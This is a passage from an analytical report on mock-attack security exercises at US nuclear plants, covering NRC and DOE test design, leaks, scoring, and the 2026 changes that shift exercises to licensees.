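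| Risk of a conflict of interest | Highest | Depends on the contractor's ties to the industry | Lowest |
| Time needed to set up | None for the existing forces | 14 to 17 months | 10 to 13 months |
| Estimated cost | Higher than the Guard | Higher than the Guard | Apparently lowest |
| Where attackers take their skills afterwards | Usually back to a plant | Depends on the contractor | Back to their battalion |

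The staff thought all three options could produce capable attackers, but they recommended the one with the greatest risk of a conflict of interest. They gave extra weight to the knowledge that guards bring back to their plants, and less weight to cost because the industry had shared little financial information. They also valued an arrangement that already worked.

The knowledge argument has some merit. During a rotation of 18 to 24 months, an attacker learns to use deception, explosives and small-unit tactics, and to get around the defences of many different plants. This makes a former attacker an excellent instructor and also a potential danger. If former attackers stay in the industry, plants can use their experience and fewer outsiders know the plants' weak points. This helps with training but doesn't make the test more trustworthy. A regulator could get much of the same benefit by sharing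 the lessons of each exercise with the plants.

Some of the staff disagreed with the recommendation and preferred the National Guard. They pointed out that using the Guard would remove the conflict of interest completely and probably save the industry money. They also worried that the NRC depended on licensees' goodwill to meet its own legal duty, because no rule requires licensees to supply attackers. The commissioners had told the staff in 2003 to be ready with an NRC force if the industry's fell short, but in 2019 the staff acknowledged that they had no contingency plan.

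The commissioners sided with the majority in October 2019. They allowed licensees to create more forces, alone or with others, if the NRC approves each one and is satisfied that any conflict of interest has been resolved. A licensee that builds its own force may have to replace as many as 24 guards while they serve as attackers, which could explain why few have wanted to build one. In early 2026 the NRC was still using only the two existing forces.

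### How the Department of Energy does it

DOE owns the weapons sites that it tests, but an office at DOE headquarters, separate from the sites, assesses their security. Each site still influences its own test, because the headquarters team selects the attacks from a catalogue that specialists at the site have written and a federal official there has approved.

DOE also uses contractors. If the NRC had accepted DOE's offer in 2003, DOE would probably have hired the attackers from Wackenhut Services, a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no nuclear power plants. Few companies have people with the right experience, so a government that wants capable attackers may end up with the same firms whoever signs the contract.

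Testers from headquarters do seem willing to report that a site failed. POGO's *Oak Ridge Y-12 Facility Fails to Protect Nuclear Materials During Mock Test* describes a later test of Y-12 by a DOE inspection team, in which the guards reportedly could not protect the site's uranium. The account relies on unnamed government sources.

DOE's tests have leaked even when independent inspectors ran them. After intruders breached security at Y-12 in July 2012, DOE sent inspectors from headquarters to examine the whole security organisation and test its guards. The inspectors had no stake in whether the site passed, but they failed to keep their test materials secret. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) examines the leak.

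## Advance notice, simulation and limits on the attackers

Even without a leak, an exercise has artificialities, which are features that a real attack would lack and that can change the result, such as time-outs and simulated explosions. Some keep people and the reactor safe, some save money or time, and some exist mainly because they help one side.

| Artificiality | Main reason for it | Side it tends to help |
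|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Safety | Guards |
| Time-outs | Safety | Usually guards |
| Lasers instead of bullets | Safety | Either, depending on cover and faulty sensors |
| Simulated explosions and fence-cutting | Safety | Attackers if controllers allow too little time for them, guards if too much |
| Fixed timetable for attacks | Cost | Guards |
| Controllers with little training | Cost | Either |
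| Attackers who start fully assembled and briefed | Cost | Attackers |
| Extra guards or barriers for the exercise | The licensee wants to pass | Guards |
| Weapons or tactics missing from the scenario | A full attack is hard to stage and to defeat | Guards |

If an exercise favours the guards and they lose anyway, the plant very probably has a real weakness, but a win does not show for certain how they would have done without the help. More of these artificial conditions favour the guards than the attackers, so a failure is generally better evidence than a pass. Errors that could help either side, such as a controller's mistake, make both results less reliable.

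### What the plant knows in advance

Between 1991 and 2001, the NRC gave licensees up to 12 months' notice of an exercise. By 2005 it had cut this to 8 to 12 weeks. The NRC Office of the Inspector General reported the same range in 2009 and explained that plants need the time for safety and logistics.

The NRC could hardly run these exercises without notice, because people with imitation weapons cannot safely surprise guards who carry live ammunition. The plant must also find a second set of guards and train a controller, usually one of its own employees, to follow each participant. If 20 guards faced ten attackers, the plant would need 30 controllers in addition to the guards on real duty. It cannot make these preparations overnight or hide them from its staff.

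The guards are not supposed to see the attack plan, but they know roughly when to expect the attack. When the GAO observed three inspections for its 2006 report, the NRC followed the same schedule of day and night attacks each time, and the attackers usually began soon after the agreed start of the exercise. NRC officials said attackers sometimes waited longer to keep the guards uncertain. Even so, visitors from other plants could learn the NRC's habits before their own inspections.

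An announced exercise can't show how alert the guards are on an ordinary night. GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003) reports that an NRC inspector found a guard who had been asleep on duty for more than half an hour. A guard is unlikely to fall asleep on the night of an announced exercise, so ordinary inspections are much more likely to find this problem.

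### Guards added for the test

Many plants used the long notice they received in the 1990s to strengthen their defences. The GAO examined reports on all 80 evaluations that the NRC had carried out by September 2001, each of which included several mock attacks. In at least 45 evaluations, the plant had given its guards extra training or had added guards, barriers or defensive positions. The plant lost at least one mock attack in ten of these 45 evaluations (22 per cent), and in 19 of the other 35 (54 per cent), where the plant apparently relied on its normal defences.

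This was not a controlled experiment, because plants chose whether to prepare, and those that did may have been better run anyway. The reports also seem to omit many of the extra guards. They mention larger guard forces in only 11 cases, but an NRC official told the GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations had used more guards than the security plan specified, on average 80 per cent more. If the official was right, at most 28 of the 80 evaluations tested a guard force of the planned size (three of the first 55 and the remaining 25), so at least seven of the 35 plants in the "normal" group must have had extra guards. Counting them as normal would tend to understate the difference between the groups, so preparation may have helped more than the percentages indicate.

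Even with this help, many plants failed their tests. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, counts 27 failures among the 57 plants that the NRC had tested by 1998. Lyman, who works on nuclear safety for the Union of Concerned Scientists, has long criticized the NRC. His figure is hard to reconcile with the GAO's total of 29 failures in 80 evaluations, unless failures became rare after 1998 or the two counts define failure differently. But the failure rate was more than a third by either count.

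A plant could also remove the extra measures once the inspectors had left, because the measures were not in its security plan and the NRC could enforce only the plan. In November 2000, the NRC stopped letting plants add guards, barriers or defensive positions for an exercise, but it carried out only eight more evaluations before it suspended the programme.

DOE gave its own sites up to a year's notice and let them make improvements before the test, but it required each site to add those improvements to its permanent security plan, and inspectors returned to check. This rule seems better because the improvements last beyond the test. It does not solve last-minute training, whose effects may fade.

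### Rubber guns and missing weapons

The GAO also criticised the equipment in the old exercises. Guards and attackers generally carried rubber guns, and controllers had to judge whether a shot had hit. In one exercise, controllers reported that they could not tell when anyone had "fired". A few exercises used lasers instead, which reproduced the stress of a real fight, according to one inspection report.

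The NRC also never used every capability in the design basis threat. The official who ran the programme told the GAO that doing so would have made the exercises too rigorous. Too many plants would have lost, and the programme might not have survived. The NRC meant to include every capability in a second round of exercises, which began in 2000, but had not done so when it suspended the programme in 2001. Holding back may have kept some useful exercises going, but it meant the NRC could not know whether plants could defeat the attacker they were legally required to defeat.

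In a letter to Representative Edward Markey, the NRC (2003) objected strongly that the GAO's report misrepresented the current high level of security and ignored substantial improvements. The GAO had already answered this in the report, explaining that most of the improvements were to the plants, not to the NRC's oversight of them, and that it had to study the old exercises because the NRC had not yet replaced them.

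By 2006 the exercises were much better. The NRC was testing plants more often, with better-trained attackers, and had adopted lasers to simulate gunfire. The attacks the GAO watched included the full number of attackers in the revised design basis threat, explosives, a vehicle bomb and a passive insider.

Some problems remained besides the predictable schedule. During a safety tour before one exercise, an employee made gestures that might have revealed the attackers' targets to the guards. At another inspection, guards could see the attackers taking up positions inside the fence. Exercises also ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, so if they stopped it near the fence, nobody learned how the guards inside would have coped if the attackers had got further. NEI officials suggested letting the attackers continue in order to test each layer of the defence, and NRC officials thought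 the idea worth considering.

Guards could exploit the fixed size of the attacking force. At one plant, some left their bullet-resistant posts and moved indoors once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat allows. They were then no longer covering a gap the attackers had made in the fence. In a real attack, a second group could have been waiting to use it.

### Four wins at Y-12

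The June 2003 test at Y-12, the weapons plant whose guards saw test information beforehand, shows how hard it can be to interpret a good result. A live test there cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the plant simulated most attacks on a computer and ran only some of them live to check the simulations. The simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four attacks in the June test. The guards won all four, which made the site's manager suspicious.

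The two guards who had watched the simulations the day before told the DOE Office of Inspector General that this had not affected what they did or what they told others. But when the investigators watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was starting. A guard who recognised those events could have worked out the target while the attackers were still on their way. After the first attack, word also spread among lower-ranking guards about the order of the remaining targets.

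The guards did better than the simulations predicted in two attacks, but the leak may not explain all of the difference. The simulations could have underestimated the guards. The live test was meant to find such errors, but the leak made it impossible to tell whether there were any. If the guards had lost one of the attacks, the manager might not have asked any questions, and the plant might have based its security plan on the other three results.

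The investigators interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar leaks before tests as far back as the mid-1980s, under several contractors. Some said a guard would follow the attackers on their preparatory tour of the site, or that trucks were parked where defenders would need cover. Managers replaced weaker guards with better ones and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. About three weeks before one exercise in late 2000 or early 2001, guards reportedly learned the target and the exact number of attackers.

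The investigators found no documents that could confirm or refute this testimony. Two employees whom witnesses had named denied leaking anything and said that Wackenhut concentrated its training on the most vulnerable places. Tests focused on the same places, so a guard might mistake good preparation for a leak. This could explain some of the stories about training, but not how guards knew the exact number of attackers. The inspector general found the witnesses credible, noted that Wackenhut had both helped plan the tests and supplied the defenders, and recommended stronger controls to keep test information from the guards.

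Wackenhut had already adopted a sensible remedy for the standby guards, which was to note where every guard was at a given moment and start the exercise from those positions. A regulator could use the same method to stop a plant from moving its guards to better positions just before a mock attack.

The 2012 leak of a security test at Y-12 resulted from carelessness, or possibly cheating. *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, an article on the trade website Manufacturing.net, reports that the government sent the test by encrypted email to the plant's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guard company. It then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a training aid. The email did not tell anyone to keep the test secret, and the employees said they had not noticed that the heading called it a test key. The inspector general was skeptical that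 they had not meant to cheat, but could not prove that they had. DOE could have avoided the problem by keeping the test from the company it was testing.

### How either side can win by mistake

Lasers make a simulated gunfight much easier to score, because sensors on each person register hits. During one inspection described in the GAO's 2006 report, the equipment showed that several guards were shooting at attackers who were too far away. With rubber guns, a controller might have counted those shots as hits.

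If a guard's sensor fails, the attackers can't remove that guard from the fight, and the plant may pass when it should have failed. If an attacker's sensor fails, the guards may lose a fight they should have won. At Y-12, witnesses said that guards had deliberately disabled sensors by taking out the batteries, putting them in backwards, or covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline. Equipment bought in 2000 could record what each person did, which would expose some kinds of tampering, but mud would still stop its sensors from working. Nobody had used the recordings to check either of the two tests that the inspector general reviewed.

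An NRC document on the laser equipment calls for plants to issue and collect it in a "sanitized" area, so that nobody accidentally brings a live round into an exercise. In April 2026 the commissioners told their staff to prepare for exercises without lasers supplied by the NRC. Unless plants adopt a common standard, results could again become hard to compare.

Time-outs can affect the result too. A controller might stop an exercise because someone has fallen on a staircase, and restart it two minutes later with everyone in the same place. The pause gives both sides time to rest and think. The guards probably gain more, because they can work out where the attack is heading while the attackers lose surprise. But a pause could also save attackers who were about to run into an ambush.

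A single bad decision by a controller can change who wins. In the invented attack on the two cooling pumps, a guard reached the first pump a minute too late. If the controller at the fence had held the attackers back two minutes too long, the guard would have arrived first, and the plant would have appeared to protect both pumps. If the controller at the second pump had wrongly ruled the guards there dead, the attackers might have destroyed both pumps.

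The plant where guards left their posts early had used volunteers from its own staff as controllers, although they had no background in security. The NRC concluded that the controllers' level of training was one reason the exercises had no definite outcome. Problems with the lasers also contributed, and the NRC decided to inspect the plant again. The first exercises had still exposed weaknesses worth correcting. The licensee said it spent $37 million in the six months between the two inspections on improvements such as raised guard posts and extra cameras. In the second inspection, the guards defended the plant successfully.

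### Capping the scenario

King told the commissioners in February 2026 about two planned changes that would further limit the attackers. He had to notify them but did not need their approval, and their April decision mentioned neither change.

One change is a scoring method that caps how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario may use. The industry was developing it, and NEI planned to submit a proposal that month for NRC staff to evaluate. A working group of the NRC and other federal agencies had recommended adapting a scoring matrix DOE uses for its own exercises.

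As a hypothetical example, suppose the cap is seven points per scenario, and a second group of attackers scores three points, a vehicle bomb three and an active insider four. The inspectors could combine any two of these features, but not all three.

King argued that a cap would keep scenarios challenging but reasonable for a private guard force. Under the cap, King said, inspectors would use intelligence to focus on the most probable features of an attack, and simpler scenarios would need fewer artificialities. The industry also expected a cap to make exercises more consistent. These arguments are reasonable, especially the one about artificialities, because controllers have to simulate and judge each additional explosion or disabled alarm, so a very elaborate attack may produce a less reliable result.

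King acknowledged that the cap could create the perception that no exercise tests the full threat. That perception is correct if the cap rules out some combinations of features that the threat allows. Testing each feature in a different exercise is not equivalent to testing them together, because the features can reinforce each other. For example, an insider who disables an alarm is more dangerous if a diversion has already drawn the guards away.

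The commissioners already consider what is reasonable for a private guard force when they set the design basis threat, so the argument for a cap on those grounds is also weaker than it looks. They described the 2003 version as the largest threat that a private force could reasonably be expected to defeat. If the threat is now too demanding, they can revise it. A cap would make the test easier without changing the official requirement, and the companies being tested would have written its first draft.

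DOE's example doesn't settle the matter either. The GAO reported in 2003 that DOE tested every capability in its design basis threat and often went beyond it. DOE's scoring matrix may work well for it now, but the NRC would be adopting the limit without necessarily matching the rest of DOE's programme. The NRC could reduce the loss by occasionally running a scenario without the limit, or at least by discussing one in a tabletop drill.

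The other change ends live testing of some tactics that are hard to simulate. King's example is the unattended opening, a narrow passage through a security boundary, such as a drainage pipe. Attackers in an exercise may not be able to cut through a real grille and crawl along the pipe, so controllers would have to decide how long this takes and when the attackers emerge. According to King, such simulations are often unrealistic and give the two sides an unfair chance to engage each other. The industry added that the simulations had used a lot of resources and led to exercises with no clear result.

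Dropping these simulations will prevent some false wins by both attackers and guards, but guards will have less reason to practise against tactics they know the exercises leave out. The NRC plans to look for weaknesses in such passages through its other inspections, but while an inspector can check that a grille is sound, they can't check how quickly the guards would find someone who had cut through it.

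## How exercises are scored and what a failure costs

Until mid-2026, an NRC-led exercise could have one of four outcomes, which the NRC defines in its report to Congress on 2025. The examples below use the invented plant, where attackers must wreck two pumps and stop a worker from opening a valve.

| Outcome | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The licensee showed that it could carry out its protective strategy effectively, following its approved plans and the NRC's requirements | The guards stop every attacker in the yard |
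| Marginal | The guards prevented the loss of a complete target set, but the attackers simulated the loss of part of it before the guards neutralised them | The attackers wreck one pump, and the guards stop them at the other |
| Ineffective | The licensee did not show that it could carry out its strategy effectively | The attackers wreck both pumps and keep everyone away from the valve |
| Indeterminate | Something abnormal skewed the exercise so much that nobody could determine the outcome | The guards win, but only because a controller held the attackers at the fence for two minutes too long |

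The full exercise described earlier was therefore marginal.

The definitions of "effective" and "ineffective" refer to the site's own strategy, so guards can save the reactor without passing. Suppose a guard at the invented plant sees the attackers crossing the yard and blocks the pump room door with a parked maintenance truck. The attackers cannot get in, and the other guards shoot them all. Neither the plan nor the guards' training mentions trucks. The NRC gives this kind of win as an example of an indeterminate exercise, because the guards used a method that the site's strategy did not include.

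The NRC has a good reason for this seemingly harsh rule. It wants to know whether the defence would work on any night, and the next shift might have no truck, or nobody who thinks of using it. If the truck is a good idea, the licensee can add it to the plan, train every shift to use it and be rated effective next time. The drawback is that quick thinking would help in a real attack, and guards who know that improvising may count against the result have a reason to stick to a plan that is failing.

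A licensee that loses an exercise can also argue that the NRC should rule it indeterminate because a laser was faulty or a controller was slow. The NRC recorded no indeterminate exercises in 2025, so the category cannot have hidden any failures that year.

### Why plants fail less often

Guards lose far less often than they did in the 1990s, although the older figure is by plant and the recent ones are by exercise. Lyman's figure for the 1990s is 27 failures among 57 plants (47 per cent). The NRC judged eight exercises ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with between zero and two each year. In 2025 it ran 33 exercises, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective.

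If the NRC ran about 33 exercises in each of those eight years, the guards failed in about 3 per cent of them (8 of 264). The pandemic disrupted the programme, so the true share may be slightly higher. For a fairer comparison, suppose that each plant in the 1990s faced four attacks, had a 15 per cent chance of losing each one, and failed if it lost any. About 48 per cent of plants would have failed (1 − 0.85⁴), which is close to Lyman's 47 per cent. On these assumptions, the chance of losing a single attack fell from about 15 per cent to 3 per cent, which is a large improvement but much smaller than a drop from 47 per cent to 3 per cent.

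Lyman puts the current failure rate at 5 to 10 per cent of plants a year. This roughly matches one or two failures in 18 inspections, the number held in 2025, although the NRC recorded no failures in 2020 or 2024.

Better security probably explains much of the fall in failures. Plants often lost in the 1990s, even though many had added guards for the test and the attackers were weaker than today's. If security had stayed the same, plants should have lost more often after 2001. Even Lyman says that plants perform significantly better now than they did in the 1990s.

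He also argues that the NRC has spent the last decade undoing some of its improvements under pressure from the industry, so easier tests could explain part of the recent record, though not the original improvement. The cut from three exercises to two in 2014 gave each plant fewer chances to lose, which lowers the share of plants that fail but not the share of exercises lost. The changes most likely to make exercises easier, such as a cap on the features in each scenario, came too late to affect the results up to 2025. Scenarios might have become milder in less visible ways, but outsiders cannot check because the NRC does not publish them.

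Rehearsal is harder to separate from real improvement. The regular drills and exercises that licensees now run should also help guards against real attackers. But guards may learn habits that work only in exercises, like those who left their posts once they had counted as many attackers as the rules allowed. A surprising scenario would help to tell the two apart, because general skill should carry over to it, unlike familiarity with the usual exercise.

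A change in the amount of practice would also help show how much of the plants' good record comes from rehearsal. In June the NRC (2026) proposed to halve the required drills to two a year and to let each guard take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of every year. Each plant would still have to run at least one full exercise a year. The NRC argues that licensees' training programmes are mature enough to need less repetition. If the proposal takes effect and rehearsal accounts for much of the good record, plants should start to lose more often.

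### From a lost exercise to a finding

Once a licensee that lost an exercise had covered the weakness and recorded it for repair, the NRC treated the loss as a performance deficiency, which means a failure to meet a requirement, or a standard the licensee had set for itself, that the licensee could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Through its significance determination process, the agency gives such findings one of four colours:

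| Colour | Significance |
|---|---|
| Green | Very low |
| White | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | Substantial |
| Red | High |

The colour affects what the NRC does next. After a Green finding, it takes no further action once the licensee has corrected the problem. For anything worse, it uses an "action matrix" based on the number and seriousness of the plant's findings and on indicators such as how reliably its intrusion alarms work. Its response can range from extra inspections to an order to shut the plant down. According to the NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), a licensee can appeal a colour only if it has already presented its case at a conference or in writing.

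The NRC tells the public when a plant has a security finding more serious than Green, but withholds the finding's colour and details because they could help an attacker.

The NRC also puts violations through a separate enforcement process, which can lead to fines, when they were wilful or interfered with its ability to oversee the plant. A licensee that deliberately leaked an attack plan to its guards would presumably fall into this category, so it could be penalised more heavily for cheating than for losing the exercise. At the two facilities that must guard against theft of nuclear material, the NRC assigns every violation one of four severity levels instead of a colour grade. It found no violations in its 2025 force-on-force inspection at one of them.

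### Why every failure was Green

All eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 led to Green findings, which means the failures were rated "very low" in significance. That rating may seem odd, because the guards could not defeat an attacker whom the law requires them to defeat.

King describes Green as the normal result of an ineffective exercise, so the grade apparently did not depend on how badly the guards had lost. The NRC had graded exercise performance separately from other security problems since 2005. The stated purpose of the last version of this procedure, the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), was to evaluate such findings objectively and consistently. A uniform grade is consistent, and the NRC probably also had practical reasons for choosing a low one. Nobody had attacked the plant, the licensee had compensated for the weakness before the inspectors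 left, and a time-out or a bad ruling by a controller might have changed the result. A White finding would have brought extra inspections because of one simulated fight.

Green was also the usual grade for security problems of every kind. In 2025 the NRC made 57 Green findings at power plants and none of any other colour.

But the NRC's method for grading ordinary security problems can treat a serious weakness more severely. The current version, the NRC's *Baseline Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026), took effect in July and did not grade the eight failures. It combines the effect of a weakness on the plant's defence with how easily an attacker could discover and use it:

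| Effect on the defence | Hard to exploit | Moderately easy | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | Green | Green |
| Medium | Green | Green | White |
| High | Green | White | Yellow |

Suppose the attackers at the invented plant destroy the whole target set because the guards' planned route across the yard has always been too slow. An unnoticed weakness that lets attackers take a complete target set, and that the defence cannot prevent, has a high effect. For exploitability, the weakness would get the top score for duration if it had existed for more than a year, and the bottom score for visibility if an attacker could learn of it only from protected plans. The procedure averages the scores, so the finding would be White. If anyone could see the problem from the public road, it would be Yellow. An inspector who found the slow route on paper could therefore give the plant a worse grade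 than it would have received for losing an exercise because of it.

Under the same procedure, inspectors may not combine several deficiencies into a more serious one. This rule suits ordinary inspections, where problems may be unrelated, better than it suits mock attacks. In the marginal exercise at the invented plant, the guard's detour and the alarm operator's delay might each be rated Green, even though together they let the attackers reach the pump. Inspectors can use a more flexible method based on qualitative judgement for rare cases that the matrix cannot handle, including substantial failures to carry out an adequate protective strategy.

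The grade is also a poor guide to what a bad result costs the licensee. The plant that spent $37 million on improvements before the NRC's return visit had not failed its first exercises. The prospect of another exercise may have given the licensee a stronger reason to spend than a Green finding would have.

### Failure as a lesson

In April 2026 the commissioners approved a different approach, telling their staff in the NRC memorandum that exercise outcomes should be about "learning and correcting any weaknesses". They accepted the part of King's proposal under which an ineffective exercise would no longer be a performance deficiency or a finding in itself. The NRC would also stop using the words "effective" and "ineffective".

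Inspectors can still issue findings for other deficiencies that an exercise reveals. If the guards lose because several of them never completed their training, for example, inspectors can issue a finding for the missing training but not for the loss. The licensee must still record and correct its weaknesses, and the NRC will review the corrections during its routine inspections. Those inspections examine a sample of a plant's corrective actions, so they may not cover every weakness from an exercise.

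King argued that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over the scenarios. A licensee that fears a bad result has a reason to argue for an easier attack and to blame the rules when it loses. If the result carries no penalty, the licensee might accept a harder scenario and be more honest in its critique. King also pointed out that time-outs and simulations can skew the outcome, so a formal finding may punish a plant for a flaw in the exercise. Industry representatives agreed and called the new approach "a more constructive oversight model".

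The history of the programme gives King's argument some support. According to Lyman, the failures of the 1990s embarrassed the industry, which pressed the NRC to end the tests. The agency did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the test team, filed a formal dissent, and other staff members backed him. After some of the dissenters went to the press, the NRC restarted the programme. The fear of losing had nearly ended the tests, but the count of failures also made the cancellation hard to defend in public. An agency that no longer counts failures will give its critics less evidence.

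The change will make licensees less accountable for correcting deficiencies, because the NRC will no longer issue a violation when a plant loses. King acknowledged only that people could see it that way. The practical loss is modest, since the violation was always Green and required little beyond the repair that the licensee had to make anyway. For the same reason, Green findings probably did little to cause the win-or-lose culture. Professional pride, the cost of repairs and the prospect of another inspection probably mattered more, and none of these will disappear with the labels. The change will also save little paperwork. King estimated the saving at about two hours per case, which comes to 16 hours for all the failures from 2018 to 2025.

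Losing the record of outcomes matters more. King noted that the annual report to Congress would need a new format because the NRC would no longer make formal decisions about outcomes. The law still requires the agency to report the results of each evaluation, but a list of lessons with no count of failures could meet that requirement. The 2025 figures may therefore be the last full-year figures that outsiders can compare with those from earlier years. The commissioners told the staff to adjust their oversight promptly if licensees' performance declines significantly. The staff will find it harder to notice a decline without a consistent measure of who won, especially while licensees are writing more of the scenarios and guards may be practising less.

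The NRC could have kept scoring the exercises but removed the penalty for losing. A plant that lost would face no violation, but the agency would still record whether the attackers had destroyed a target set and publish the yearly total. Losing would still be embarrassing, so some arguments over scenarios would continue, but the record would at least show whether the new approach was working.

The NRC's July overview of the security grading system no longer lists a procedure for exercises, although the latest version of that procedure took effect only in January. The staff can also now change the grading system without the commissioners' approval, according to the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-25-0087* (2026).

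### A new definition of sabotage

The NRC's June 2026 proposal would also change what the guards must prevent, from core damage and spent fuel sabotage themselves to a release of radioactive material that exceeds dose limits set elsewhere in the NRC's licensing rules.

Suppose the attackers at the invented plant destroy both pumps and block the valve, and the core melts. The containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, holds in most of the radioactive material, and nobody outside receives a dose above the limit. The defence has failed under the present objective but may have succeeded under the proposed one.

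Lyman objects that attackers could cause a meltdown as severe as the partial one at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant in 1979, and the NRC would not call it radiological sabotage. Lyman's employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that release more radiation than that accident did.

The NRC mainly argues that the new objective would suit many kinds of reactor, including designs without a conventional core. It also says that existing plants would not have to change anything, because they would comply by continuing to prevent core damage and spent fuel sabotage. The argument is good for new designs, because a rule about core damage makes little sense for a reactor without a conventional core. It is less convincing for existing plants, because they could still choose the new approach, and some would have a financial reason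 to.

A licensee that chose the new objective would look for "achievable target sets". These are targets that the attackers in the design basis threat could destroy, where nobody could stop or reverse the consequences before the release exceeded the dose limits. If a plant had none, and could show this without relying on guards, alarms or emergency action by its workers, it would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule. If it had to rely on some of those measures to show this, it could limit its security programme to making sure they worked. A plant with achievable target sets would still need the full programme.

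This would probably reduce the number of targets in exercises. An attack that destroyed both pumps might no longer count as a loss if the licensee's analysis showed that the containment would hold. Much would then depend on that analysis, which would have to allow for attackers deliberately damaging the containment or delaying the emergency crews, as doesn't happen in an accident. A mock attack could test some of these assumptions, but only if the inspectors were free to choose targets that the licensee had ruled out.

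The proposal would also remove the requirement for at least ten armed responders and let some plants rely on local police. The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also covers subjects such as drug testing, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Chairman Ho Nieh said in the NRC's announcement that the existing rules reflect the threats and technologies of the past.

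Public comments closed on 27 July. As of 1 September, the NRC planned to issue the final rule on 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which follows the NRC's published schedule.

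## Whether the regulator or the operator should run the test

In April 2026, the commissioners changed how failures are treated. They also decided that the NRC would stop running mock attacks after 2028 and instead watch exercises that licensees run themselves. The industry had proposed much the same thing about 25 years earlier.

Running a test involves several separate powers. Someone has to choose the target, write the attack, supply the attackers and their equipment, and judge the result. A regulator can give up some of these powers and keep others, and the NRC is giving them up in stages:

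| Power | NRC-led exercise until mid-2026 | NRC-led exercise until 2028, if the licensee chooses to write the scenario | Licensee's own exercise from 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and routes of attack | NRC | NRC | Unclear |
| Detailed scenario | NRC | Licensee, with NRC approval | Licensee, perhaps with NRC approval |
| Attackers | Industry force under NRC supervision | Industry force under NRC supervision | Licensee |
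| Laser equipment | NRC | NRC | Licensee |
| Assessment | NRC, with a formal result | NRC, without a formal result | NRC, as an observer |

### What an observer cannot see

One way to rank these powers is by how easily an inspector who only watched the exercise could tell that a licensee had misused them. Bad judging is fairly easy to spot, since an inspector standing nearby can object if a controller rules an attacker dead after a shot that plainly missed. Half-hearted attackers are harder to catch, but an experienced observer will notice some of them.

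If the licensee picks the equipment that its guards protect best as the target, an inspector watching the exercise may see no sign that the test was too easy. The attackers can try their hardest, the controllers can be scrupulous, and the plant can win fairly, but the inspector learns nothing about a weak point elsewhere on the site. To recognise that the licensee had avoided it, the inspector would have to study the plant and work out better attacks, which is most of the planning that observation is supposed to save.

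A regulator should therefore be most reluctant to give up choosing the target, the routes and the attackers' capabilities. If the regulator has fixed those and can reject the scenario, it matters less who writes the details, though it still matters somewhat. At the invented plant, a licensee could schedule the diversion at the main gate ten minutes before the break-in at the far fence, giving the guards time to recognise the trick and return to their posts. A hurried reviewer might miss this, though a careful one would probably catch it.

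The power to order another exercise is also valuable. An observer who suspects that an exercise was too easy can do little about it if the next one is three years away and the licensee will design that one too.

### The first programme and Orrik's dissent

The NRC held most of these powers in its first programme, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, which began in 1991. Its team, helped by contractors from the US special forces, chose the scenarios using intelligence about real threats, but the industry supplied the attackers.

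The NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating when its managers cancelled the programme in 1998. Orrik dissented through a formal procedure called a differing professional view. The NRC's index of the papers, which date from August 1998, includes a one-page note from a supporter who thought a growing threat at home and abroad strengthened Orrik's case. The NRC's *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View* mentions three staff members from one of the agency's regional offices alongside Orrik.

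Lyman says senior managers refused to change their minds. On 10 November, after the dispute had reached the press, the NRC (1998) announced that its chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, had ordered the tests to resume immediately, starting with the 11 plants that had never had one. Without the dissent, those plants might have gone untested for years.

NEI, the industry's trade association, then offered an alternative in which plants would run their own mock attacks and the NRC would observe. Orrik filed a second dissent, calling the plan "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". In July 2001 the NRC (2001) nevertheless announced a one-year pilot of a licensee-run programme, the Safeguards Performance Assessment. Lyman believes the agency was on its way to adopting the industry's plan, but in the announcement the NRC described the pilot partly as a way to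 find out whether the new programme could replace the old one.

The attacks of 11 September came two months later and made weaker security politically unpopular. Edward Markey, then a member of the House of Representatives, promoted the provision that became section 170D in 2005. With it, Congress wrote into law a programme that the NRC had cancelled once and had considered replacing.

### From NEI's letters to the April decision

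NEI returned to the subject in 2025. The NRC's background material for King's paper summarises three letters that show how quickly the industry's request grew.

On 31 March NEI asked only that licensees have a larger part in NRC-led exercises. The NRC would list the features it wanted in an attack, the licensee would write a scenario containing them, and the NRC would approve it. On 23 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its oversight of reactors. On 31 July NEI asked the agency to end NRC-led exercises at operating plants and let licensees run their own, with a focus on credible threats and tactics. On 2 September it repeated this request but said it could accept its March proposal, with a few additions, if the NRC refused.

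King's proposals of February 2026 were close to the fallback, except that he wanted two NRC-led exercises. He argued that with only one, a single time-out or clumsy simulation could distort the NRC's whole view of a plant. In his paper, he told the commissioners that NEI wanted to end NRC-led exercises, but he did not recommend that the NRC only observe.

The commissioners' memorandum of 2 April sets out a different plan. Until the cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will lead one exercise in each inspection, let licensees write the scenario if they wish, and keep observing a separate exercise that the licensee conducts. The commissioners asked for cheaper ways to observe, such as sending fewer inspectors, using more technology, and watching only a sample of the guards, attackers and controllers. After 2028, the NRC will observe a single licensee-conducted exercise and will no longer lead any itself.

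The staff must explain how they will make the change by June 2028, in an information paper, which does not require a vote. They must also ask outsiders about any "unintended consequences or burdens" of losing the laser equipment and attackers that the NRC now provides. The memorandum gives no specific reason for ending NRC-led exercises.

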